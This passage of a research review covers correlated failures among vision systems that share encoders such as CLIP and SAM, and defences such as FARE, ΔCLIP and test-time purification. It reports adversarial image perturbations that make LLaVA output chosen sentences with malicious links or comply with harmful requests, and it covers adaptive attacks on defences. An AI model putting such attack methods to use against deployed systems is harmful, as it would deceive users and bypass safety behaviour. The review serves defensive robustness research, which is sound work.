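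Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the networks trained from scratch learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, and that CLIP's much broader training helped the other classifiers avoid them. Both networks had learned from the same photographs, so the experiment compares two kinds of sharing and has no case without sharing. In a similar test on RoBERTa, a language model, training only new heads again gave a higher ratio than full fine-tuning. But a method that left 99.92% of the weights unchanged gave about the same ratio as full fine-tuning, so the number of copied weights is a poor predictor of how often systems fail together.

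The most detailed evidence on vision comes from Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Different Models, Shared Failures*. They froze 11 public encoders, including two sizes of OpenAI's CLIP. For each of five medical tasks, they trained four small heads on each encoder from different random starts. They measured how strongly two systems' Dice scores correlate across images. A correlation of 1 means the two systems do well and badly on the same images.

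The first two columns of numbers cover five encoders with the same basic architecture, including CLIP. The last column covers pairs of different encoders from the whole collection, apart from two closely related versions of DINOv2.

| Task | Same encoder | Same architecture, other training | Different encoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.981 | 0.774 | 0.675 |
| Heart chamber | 0.993 | 0.779 | 0.638 |
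| Brain tumour | 0.988 | 0.709 | 0.587 |
| Optic cup | 0.960 | 0.358 | 0.310 |
| Optic disc | 0.971 | 0.242 | 0.230 |

Systems with the same encoder had almost the same strengths and weaknesses, while sharing only an architecture mattered much less. In a larger set of 17 encoders, different releases from one family, such as two sizes of CLIP, fell in between. Their average correlations ranged from 0.400 to 0.745 across the tasks, compared with 0.194 to 0.650 for encoders from different families.

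The first column probably overstates how alike two real products would be. Each head is a linear classifier trained on the same images for the same task, and different random starts lead to nearly the same classifier. Two companies building on CLIP would usually have different training images and often different tasks.

Choi and colleagues also estimated how many independent systems a group is worth. They count an image as a failure if its Dice score is in the lowest third of all scores for the task. If the failures of $M$ systems have an average correlation of $\rho$, the group's *effective size* is

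$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

Four systems have an effective size of 4 if their failures are uncorrelated and 1 if they always fail together. With four different encoders, the average effective size was 1.56 for polyps and 2.92 for the optic disc. The figure for polyps implies a correlation of about 0.5 between failures. At that correlation, two systems that each fail on a third of images would both fail on about 23% of all images, roughly twice the 11% expected if their failures were independent. Using different encoders therefore helps, but failures remain far from independent.

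Fine-tuning didn't stop systems with a shared encoder from failing together. When Choi and colleagues fine-tuned every encoder on the optic cup task at the higher of two learning rates, the average correlation between systems that started from the same encoder barely changed, from 0.867 to 0.871 (both averages include the related DINOv2 pair). The correlation between systems with different encoders rose from 0.310 to 0.657, and the effective size of four systems fell from 2.42 to 1.65. On polyps, the effective size hardly changed. One explanation for the rise on the optic cup task is that fine-tuning trained all the encoders on the same images, which would also fit Bommasani and colleagues' result for networks trained from scratch.

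Systems can have much in common without sharing an encoder. Five models trained with nnU-Net, a standard medical segmentation program, on different splits of the same optic cup data together had an effective size of 1.26. On CT scans, two versions of one released system and one version of another together had an effective size of 1.07. The first system had learned partly from labels that the second helped produce, so it may have learned some of the second's errors.

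Similar systems are also easier to attack as a group. In *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found that an attacker needed more separate perturbations to fool a varied group of small image classifiers than to fool a uniform one.

### Commercial systems

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, studied commercial services already in use, including three, from Google, Microsoft and Face++, that label the emotion on a face. The table shows error rates on four collections of photographs. The last two columns are based on the product of the three services' error rates.

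| Photographs | Most accurate service | All three wrong | Expected if independent | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB | 28.3% | 15.2% | 3.8% | 4.0 |
| AFNET | 27.7% | 17.8% | 3.2% | 5.6 |
| EXPW | 27.2% | 18.1% | 3.6% | 5.1 |
| FER+ | 15.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% | 4.1 |

When the most accurate service was wrong, the other two were also wrong between 42% and 67% of the time, so switching services would often not have helped. The ratio can be high even when shared failures are rare. It was far higher for some speech services, at about 260 on one collection of spoken commands, but all three of those services failed on only 1% of recordings.

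Updates were less likely to fix errors on inputs that every service got wrong. Between 2020 and 2022, when one service improved, inputs that the other two services also got wrong made up 27% of the errors it could have corrected, but only 10% of the errors it did correct.

These services may share encoders or training data, but their owners don't publish enough for Toups and colleagues to check. People share no model weights, but they also fail together. On 656 photographs of skin lesions, two dermatologists' answers coincided even more than those of two AI models. The models, however, showed a racial pattern that the dermatologists did not. On the darkest skin, the models failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected if their failures were independent. On the lightest skin, they failed together 1.5 points less often than expected.

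### When the input is simply hard

Systems that have nothing in common can still fail on the same blurred or ambiguous picture. Toups and colleagues found that they could reproduce the joint failures in their data by assuming that about a quarter of inputs were 3.5 times as likely as average to cause an error. Under that assumption, each system in the example of five systems with 10% error rates would fail on 35% of the hard inputs and about 1.7% of the rest. All five would fail together on 0.13% of inputs, about 130 times the rate expected by chance, even without a shared encoder. A joint failure rate above chance is therefore weak evidence of a shared cause.

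Comparing the systems with people can help show how much of their shared failure comes from difficult images. On FER+, all three services failed more often on faces whose emotion people disagreed about, but they also failed on some faces that people found clear. On skin lesions, difficulty explained more of the shared failures. When both dermatologists were right, the two models failed together no more often than expected by chance.

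An image can be easy for people and hard for every vision system, so it is better to estimate difficulty from other systems than from people. Research on language models shows how much accounting for difficulty can matter. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard and 42% on another, about double the rate expected by chance or more. More accurate models agreed more. When *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) allowed each question to have its own difficulty, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

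Adjusting for difficulty can also hide a real shared weakness. Jo and colleagues trained 40 random forests, all models of one type, to predict people's incomes. When they estimated difficulty from the random forests alone, the models' errors seemed unrelated, because anything they all got wrong counted as hard. The correlation appeared only after the researchers added other types of model. Similarly, if every system in a test contains CLIP, an image that CLIP handles badly will look hard, so the measure of difficulty has to come from systems that don't use it.

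Choi and colleagues did this for their medical tasks. They grouped the encoders into eight families, used four families to estimate how hard each image was, and removed that difficulty from the scores of the other four. They repeated this for all 70 ways to choose the four families. Systems with the same or closely related encoders remained more correlated than others every time, and on average the gap grew. Image difficulty may explain much of why systems with different encoders fail together, but it doesn't explain the added correlation between systems that share an encoder.

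### Tracing which systems share a model

To estimate how many people a shared weakness could affect, researchers need to know which systems contain which model. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) shows how hard this is to find out, though it studies a different kind of weakness. The researchers started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged for software flaws, and searched for other projects that used them.

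| Where they looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 5,040 projects that mention 3,757 of the models |
| Published software packages | 185 packages, from 111 projects |
| Models fine-tuned from flagged ones | 419 child models, from 136 of the flagged models |
| Apps hosted by Hugging Face | 1,239 apps that mention 657 of the models |

Most of these flaws are in how a model's file works, not in what the model has learned. Some file formats, for example, let hidden code run when someone loads the model, which could allow an attacker to take over the computer. Saving the same weights in a safer format removes that flaw without changing the model's answers, but it wouldn't stop CLIP from mistaking a written word for an object, because that error is in the weights. These counts therefore don't show how many systems have inherited an error in perception.

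The database had flagged 43 of the 419 child models, or about 10%, but this doesn't give the rate at which child models inherit software flaws, because those without a flag may not have been scanned. One flagged language model had 24 children, most of them unscanned, and only four had moved to a safer format. YOLO11, which detects objects in images, had the most children of any flagged model, with 100.

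The methods can still be used to study errors in perception, but they would miss some of the systems built on a model. Nguyen and colleagues found derived models through a tag in which developers name the model they started from. A developer who copies CLIP's image encoder into a chat model may name only the language model, or nothing. The researchers also searched code for each model's exact name, which would miss a renamed copy, such as LibreYOLO's copy of SAM, and they couldn't search private code. They say their counts are probably too low.

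Nguyen and colleagues examined the common ways developers load these models and found no code that checked a model's origin or integrity. Developers of ordinary software can use tools that warn them when a package they depend on has a known flaw. Nguyen and colleagues propose records for models that would let similar warnings reach fine-tuned versions and apps. If these records also covered errors in perception, someone who found a new weakness in CLIP could notify the developers who had declared that they use it.

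When developers don't disclose which components their systems use, joint failures can suggest that the systems share one. Bommasani and colleagues point out that measuring these failures requires only the systems' answers, and that a high ratio could justify asking companies which components they share. A high ratio wouldn't prove that they share any, because hard inputs also raise it.

### Weighing shared failures against a better encoder

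Avoiding a shared encoder makes systems less accurate if the alternatives are worse, and it may barely reduce how often they all fail together. Suppose the five systems in the example each switched to a different encoder, and their error rates rose from 10% to 15%. If their failures became independent, all five would fail on less than 0.01% of inputs instead of 8%. But typically about half of the best commercial face service's errors were errors for all three services. If half of each system's errors were still common to all five, they would fail together on 7.5% of inputs, only slightly less than the original 8%.

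The balance also depends on how people use the systems. Someone who relies on a single system is better off with the more accurate encoder, whichever encoders other products use. Shared failures matter when one system checks another, or when a person rejected by one organisation applies to another. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) consider repeated applications of this sort, in areas such as hiring and lending. They doubt that using one algorithm everywhere raises the risk of shutting the same people out, and conclude that the objections to monoculture either fail or are not decisive. Raghavan also helped prove the 2021 theorem, which shows that a shared algorithm can do harm but doesn't establish that it usually does.

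A shared encoder also lets developers correct an error in one place. If a repair removed half of the 8 percentage points that the encoder contributes in the example, each system's error rate would fall from 10% to 6%, and systemic failures would fall from 8% to 4%. The repair would target exactly the inputs on which all the systems fail, whereas separate improvements to the commercial services seldom corrected errors on such inputs. The benefit depends on developers adopting the new encoder and on the correction persisting in the systems they build with it.

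## Repairing the encoder once for all its users

Because other systems copy an encoder's weights, repairing the encoder may protect those systems too. Nern and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect this, since it shows that linear heads built on an encoder are protected when attacks barely change the encoder's features. In most tests of the idea, researchers harden CLIP's image encoder against adversarial perturbations and then put it into the chat model LLaVA.

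### Fine-tuning CLIP on attacked pictures

Adversarial training searches for the most damaging perturbation of each training picture before adjusting the weights. The search takes many extra passes through the network, so researchers first tried the method on the released CLIP instead of training a new model.

Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced the first such method, TeCoA. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of these defences, explains that standard adversarial training destroys CLIP's zero-shot ability because it breaks the match between image and text features. TeCoA therefore keeps CLIP's text encoder in the loss. For a picture $x$ of class $y$, the loss is

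$$L_{\text{TeCoA}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\left[-\log\frac{e^{s_y(z)}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{s_k(z)}}\right]$$

where $z$ is the altered picture and $s_k(z)$ is the similarity between its features and those of a caption for class $k$. This resembles the image half of CLIP's original loss, with a fixed list of $K$ class captions in place of the captions in a batch.

TeCoA raised accuracy under attack by more than 31 points, averaged over ImageNet and 15 other datasets. Mao and colleagues also tried visual prompt tuning, which trains a small additional input and leaves CLIP's weights unchanged. It worked better than fine-tuning when the loss used no text, but worse when the loss included text. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) reports that the original TeCoA trained only against weak attacks, with two steps and a perturbation budget of 1/255.

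TeCoA's loss has two weaknesses when other models reuse the encoder. Its captions cover only ImageNet's classes, so the loss doesn't prevent training from distorting the features of other subjects. It also uses cosine similarity, so fine-tuning could double every feature without changing CLIP's predictions. LLaVA would then receive features twice as large as those it was trained on.

### Keeping the features where they were

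Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, closed both gaps with a method called FARE. Let $\phi_0$ be the original encoder and $\phi$ the copy that they fine-tune. The loss is

$$L_{\text{FARE}} = \max_{\lVert z-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_0(x)\rVert^2$$

The loss requires no labels or captions. The unaltered picture is an allowed choice of $z$, so the loss can be small only if the new encoder's features are also close to the old one's on clean pictures. For example, if the loss for a picture is 0.04, its new features lie within 0.2 of the original clean features, with or without an attack within the budget.

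This is why a chat model can switch encoders without retraining. LLaVA's connecting layer and language model learned to interpret the original features, and the new encoder supplies nearly the same ones. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that CLIP's similarity scores change little if the features do:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),v)-\cos(\phi_0(x),v)\big| \;\le\; \frac{2\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_0(x)\rVert}{\lVert\phi_0(x)\rVert}$$

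Here $v$ stands for the features of any caption. If the original features have length 10 and move by 0.5, no similarity changes by more than 0.1. This guarantee is loose for CLIP, because much smaller differences in similarity can change its answer.

The formula also describes the encoder's final output, but LLaVA uses the features of individual patches, so the swap has to be tested there. Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the encoder for two passes over ImageNet, using about 0.2% of the compute needed to train CLIP, and put it into LLaVA-1.5, leaving everything else unchanged. They then attacked each complete model using its own weights. The table gives CIDEr scores for COCO captions and percentage accuracy on VQAv2 questions.

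| LLaVA's encoder | Captions, clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 | Questions, clean | At 2/255 | At 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

Robustness passes to LLaVA through the encoder, since no other part of the model changed. But an attacker who downloads the repaired encoder can still do serious damage. With perturbations of up to 4/255, LLaVA with the stronger FARE encoder loses 60% of its caption score.

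The swap protects much better against an attacker who has only the old model. The original LLaVA had a caption score of 3.1 on pictures attacked at 4/255 using that model. The two versions with FARE encoders scored 115.5 and 105.3 on the same pictures, about as high as they did on clean ones.

FARE also stopped attacks that make LLaVA output an exact sentence, such as one with a link to a malicious website. At a perturbation budget of 4/255, these attacks succeeded every time with the original CLIP and never in 150 attempts with FARE trained at that budget.

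The loss of accuracy on clean images varies by subject. With the stronger FARE encoder, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 74.9% to 70.4% on ImageNet, but from 62.6% to 18.3% on EuroSAT's satellite pictures. A developer who checked only ordinary photographs would miss the larger loss. LLaVA also became worse at judging whether an object is present in a picture.

*Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a caption-based loss to FARE's. The added loss pulls an attacked picture's features towards the picture's own caption and away from the most similar wrong caption in the batch. Under attacks of strength 4/255, LLaVA's average caption score rose from 30.6 with FARE trained on the same COCO pictures to 32.7, and its accuracy on questions rose from 23.6% to 24.5%. Scores on unattacked pictures fell slightly.

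The choice of wrong caption can change accuracy by far more than those small gains. When the researchers used the least similar caption instead, CLIP's average accuracy at 2/255 fell from 38.9% to 0.2%, because that caption is so easy to reject that training has almost nothing to correct.

*Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes another method. In all the reported comparisons after fine-tuning on Conceptual Captions, it loses less clean accuracy than TeCoA, and in all but one it loses less than FARE.

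### Training a robust encoder from the start

Adversarial training on far more data has helped much more than changes to the loss. In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a new CLIP-type model, ΔCLIP, on attacked pictures throughout. They used DataComp's web data, with 5.12 billion examples in the first of three stages. The attack budget was 4/255 in the first two stages and 8/255 in the last. Training took about a week on a large cluster of Google's AI chips.

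They then trained LLaVA on ΔCLIP in the usual way, with clean pictures only. In a second version, they trained LLaVA on attacked pictures too. The table uses the same two tasks as the previous table, but different samples.

| LLaVA's encoder | Captions, clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 | Questions, clean | At 4/255 | At 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | 121.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 | 71.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
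| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 106.8 | 52.8 | 30.4 | 66.4 | 30.5 | 20.7 |
| ΔCLIP | 120.1 | 100.1 | 76.4 | 74.8 | 59.6 | 41.1 |
| ΔCLIP, LLaVA trained on attacks at 8/255 | 108.6 | 95.4 | 81.3 | 69.5 | 61.0 | 52.4 |

The third row is the strongest evidence that robustness can be inherited from the encoder. The language model never trained on attacked pictures, yet LLaVA kept 83% of its caption score at an attack budget of 4/255. Training LLaVA on attacked pictures helped mainly at the larger budget and lowered its scores on clean pictures.

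When Wang, Xie and colleagues tried to train LLaVA on attacked pictures with the ordinary CLIP encoder, the model collapsed completely. In their setup, training LLaVA could not make up for a fragile encoder.

Part of ΔCLIP's advantage comes from factors other than adversarial training. The model is larger than OpenAI's ViT-L/14, takes larger input images than the standard version and was trained partly on rewritten captions. It remained weak on satellite images, with 37.8% accuracy on clean EuroSAT images and 5.0% under attack at 4/255.

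Wang, Xie and colleagues suggest that ΔCLIP could often replace ordinary CLIP directly. That is plausible for zero-shot classification, where a user can replace the text encoder too. But ΔCLIP was not trained to match OpenAI's features, so a system whose head was trained on those features would need a new one.

In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) tested whether existing robust encoders could work with CLIP's text features. They trained only a matrix $W$ that maps the robust encoder's features $\phi_r(x)$ to CLIP's image features $\phi_0(x)$, by minimising the average of $\lVert\phi_0(x)-W\phi_r(x)\rVert^2$. Large encoders trained on web-scale attacked data stayed robust after this mapping. Smaller encoders trained only on attacked ImageNet data lost much of their robustness, even against perturbations of size 1/255.

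Malik and colleagues then trained LLaVA on the large encoders. With the largest encoder, the caption score at 4/255 was 76.6, compared with 35.1 for FARE. But accuracy on questions about text in clean pictures was only 24.3%, compared with 44.1% for CLIP and 33.4% for FARE. A document reader built on this encoder would therefore be much less useful.

### Cleaning each picture as it arrives

Developers who cannot change the encoder can try to undo a perturbation before CLIP processes the picture. One method, the test-time counterattack, adds a second small perturbation that pushes the picture's features away from their current position, on the assumption that an attack may have moved them there (*When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder*, 2026). *ATAC* (2025) points out that moving the features away from a wrong position does not necessarily move them towards the right one.

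Wang, Zhang and colleagues (September 2026) use a backdoor as a defence in *Backdoor as Probe*. They compare clean and attacked pictures to find the average change that attacks cause inside one layer of CLIP. They then edit that layer so that a similar change produces a strong, known signal. If a new picture's signal exceeds a threshold, the system moves the picture's features in three steps, two away from their current position and one towards the region that clean pictures occupy. It does not correct other pictures.

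The table gives average zero-shot accuracy on 16 datasets, with attacks at 1/255. R-TPT, an earlier defence, adjusts CLIP's text prompt for each picture and combines the answers from several altered views.

| Defence | Clean pictures | Attacked pictures | Average time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 1.0% | 3.4 ms |
| Counterattack | 55.0% | 24.5% | 34.2 ms |
| R-TPT | 63.3% | 51.2% | 176.3 ms |
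| *Backdoor as Probe* | 61.1% | 52.3% | 30.6 ms |

The average times give equal weight to clean and attacked pictures. The new method takes 3.75 ms on a clean picture, so it would add little processing time to a service that receives few attacks.

It is less effective at 4/255. Against a stronger attack, it kept 35.3% accuracy on general object datasets but only 8.2% on scenes, where R-TPT kept 26.4%. The simple counterattack scored below 1% on both.

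The protection hardly extended to LLaVA. Against two attacks designed for chat models, each with a budget of 16/255, the method raised LLaVA's caption score from 21.1 to 24.6 out of 100 under one and from 19.1 to 23.6 under the other. The budget was larger than in the CLIP tests, which may explain part of the difference.

### When the attacker knows the defence

Most tests of these defences assume that the attacker does not know about them. *FPT-Noise* (2025) and *Beyond False Stability* (2026) both compute perturbations on plain CLIP and then apply the defence. *FPT-Noise* reports an average accuracy gain of 52.41 points measured this way. *Beyond False Stability* argues that the assumption is realistic because attackers can download CLIP but may not know what a service has added to it. That is reasonable for one private service, but a defence that thousands of developers adopt will not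 stay secret.

An *adaptive* evaluation attacks the complete defended system. If the defence is a counterattack, the attacker would include it in the calculation and look for a picture that CLIP still misclassifies after the counterattack. Many defences do badly in such tests because, like the two-pixel encoder with the flipped sign, they stop known perturbations without making the encoder's features stable.

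A weak attack can also make a defence look better than it is. Schlarmann and colleagues ran their exact-sentence attacks for 10,000 steps because the attacks succeeded much less often with 500.

*Backdoor as Probe* includes a partly adaptive test on ImageNet, in which the attacker tries to cause a wrong answer while keeping the warning signal low. This reduced accuracy at 1/255 from 39.6% to 27.2%. When the researchers gave more weight to hiding the signal, accuracy rose to 34.7%, presumably because this weakened the attack too much. The attack did not account for the correction steps, so one that did could push accuracy below 27.2%.

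An adaptive attacker can always reuse the original perturbation, so a well-run adaptive attack should do at least as much damage as a fixed one. If it does less, the search probably stopped too early or got stuck.

### Repairs to Segment Anything

Researchers have done less to harden SAM. *Robust SAM*, a separate project from the RobustSAM model for degraded photographs, retrains 512 numbers at the end of SAM's image encoder. The method writes the weights of the last convolutional layers as

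$$W = \sum_i p_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

and trains only the multipliers $p_i$. Each multiplier strengthens or weakens one fixed pattern $u_i v_i^{\top}$, so training can change how much the layers use a pattern but cannot create a new one. The researchers trained on attacked pictures from PASCAL VOC with a budget of 16/255. The table shows mean IoU before and after the repair, using the strongest of their three attacks.

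| Pictures | Attacked, before | Attacked, after | Clean with boxes, before | Clean with boxes, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC | 6.4 | 35.0 | 87.1 | 80.9 |
| COCO | 5.9 | 29.6 | 78.8 | 64.2 |
| SA-1B | 8.1 | 36.0 | 94.0 | 74.0 |

With clicks instead of boxes, clean scores rose on VOC and COCO, possibly because training on VOC's object masks taught SAM to choose the whole object when a click is ambiguous.

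The researchers do not report any new attack computed on the repaired model, so the improvement under attack may apply only to perturbations made for the original SAM. They also did not test whether the improvement carries over to systems built on the repaired encoder.

Wang and colleagues tested two ways to defend SAM 3 against their universal perturbation on images, at 8/255. One freezes the encoders and retrains the head on clean and attacked images. The other, prompt ensembling, submits each request in four phrasings, such as "all dogs" and "a photo of dogs", and keeps the objects whose average score is high enough. The table gives average precision.

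| Defence | Clean pictures | Original perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.43 | 18.73 |
| Retrained head | 60.62 | 20.84 |
| Prompt ensembling | 16.55 | 2.03 |

The retrained head gained little even though it had trained on images with the same perturbation. This is what one would expect if the damage occurs in the frozen encoder's features. The attack reduces precision less with prompt ensembling, but only because there is so little precision left to lose.

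The same flaw affects a video filter that discards objects whose scores or outlines change too much between frames. When the attacker altered only the first frame, the filter lowered precision on the later frames from 43.45 to 28.90. It also lowered precision on unaltered clips from 47.45 to 31.44.

Wang and colleagues also computed a new perturbation against SAM 3 with its retrained head. Precision was 32.28 under this adaptive attack and 20.84 under the old perturbation. The adaptive attack should have done at least as much damage as the old perturbation, so they probably did not optimise it fully. The higher precision is therefore not evidence that retraining the head made SAM 3 safer.

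### Deciding whether to adopt a repair

A repaired encoder is worth using only if attacks are common or harmful enough to outweigh any loss on clean pictures. In Schlarmann and colleagues' test, the stronger FARE encoder lowers LLaVA's caption score by 13.1 points on clean pictures and raises it by 37.8 points on pictures attacked at 4/255. It therefore improves the average only if more than about 26% of pictures are attacked ($13.1/(13.1+37.8)$). For ΔCLIP, the threshold is below 2%. The average can understate a repair's value, though, because one false link may do more harm than many slightly worse captions.

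The protection also weakens when an attack changes pixels by more than the limit used in training. With pixel changes of up to 16/255, Wang, Xie and colleagues made LLaVA output an exact sentence in 65.0% of attempts with FARE trained at 4/255, and in 3.3% with the version of ΔCLIP and LLaVA trained on attacks at 8/255. Some perturbations against their hardened models contained visible fragments of the target sentence, so training against small pixel changes may leave the models open to attacks with written words.

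FARE can still help against perturbations larger than those used in its training. Schlarmann and colleagues tested attacks meant to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when using the original CLIP and 13 when using FARE. With attacks at 16/255, it complied with 24 and 15, respectively. The researchers warn that better attacks might reduce FARE's advantage.

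Publishing a better encoder does not help systems that keep the old one. Developers who fine-tuned CLIP cannot switch to the new weights without losing what their encoder learned for their task. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE to the fine-tuned encoder instead. In practice, this means using that encoder's own features for clean images as the target. Fine-tuning an encoder after hardening it is less predictable. In Nern and colleagues' tests, full fine-tuning removed most of one encoder's robustness but increased another's.

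A developer whose system contains an unchanged, frozen CLIP encoder can most easily swap in a published FARE version and test it on clean pictures from the intended task. The FARE version must match the CLIP version it replaces. In Wang, Xie and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on questions about text in pictures was 46.1% with its usual 336-pixel encoder and 27.1% with a FARE encoder, probably in part because the FARE encoder takes smaller pictures.

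If the developer can retrain the head, a new head on ΔCLIP should give more protection with a smaller loss of clean accuracy. If neither the encoder nor the head can be changed, a test-time defence may stop perturbations computed on plain CLIP, but the developer should test it against attacks designed with the defence in mind. For SAM 3, neither the retrained head nor the changes to prompts and video processing protect comparably well, so a developer who expects attacks would need a hardened encoder, which none of these studies provides.
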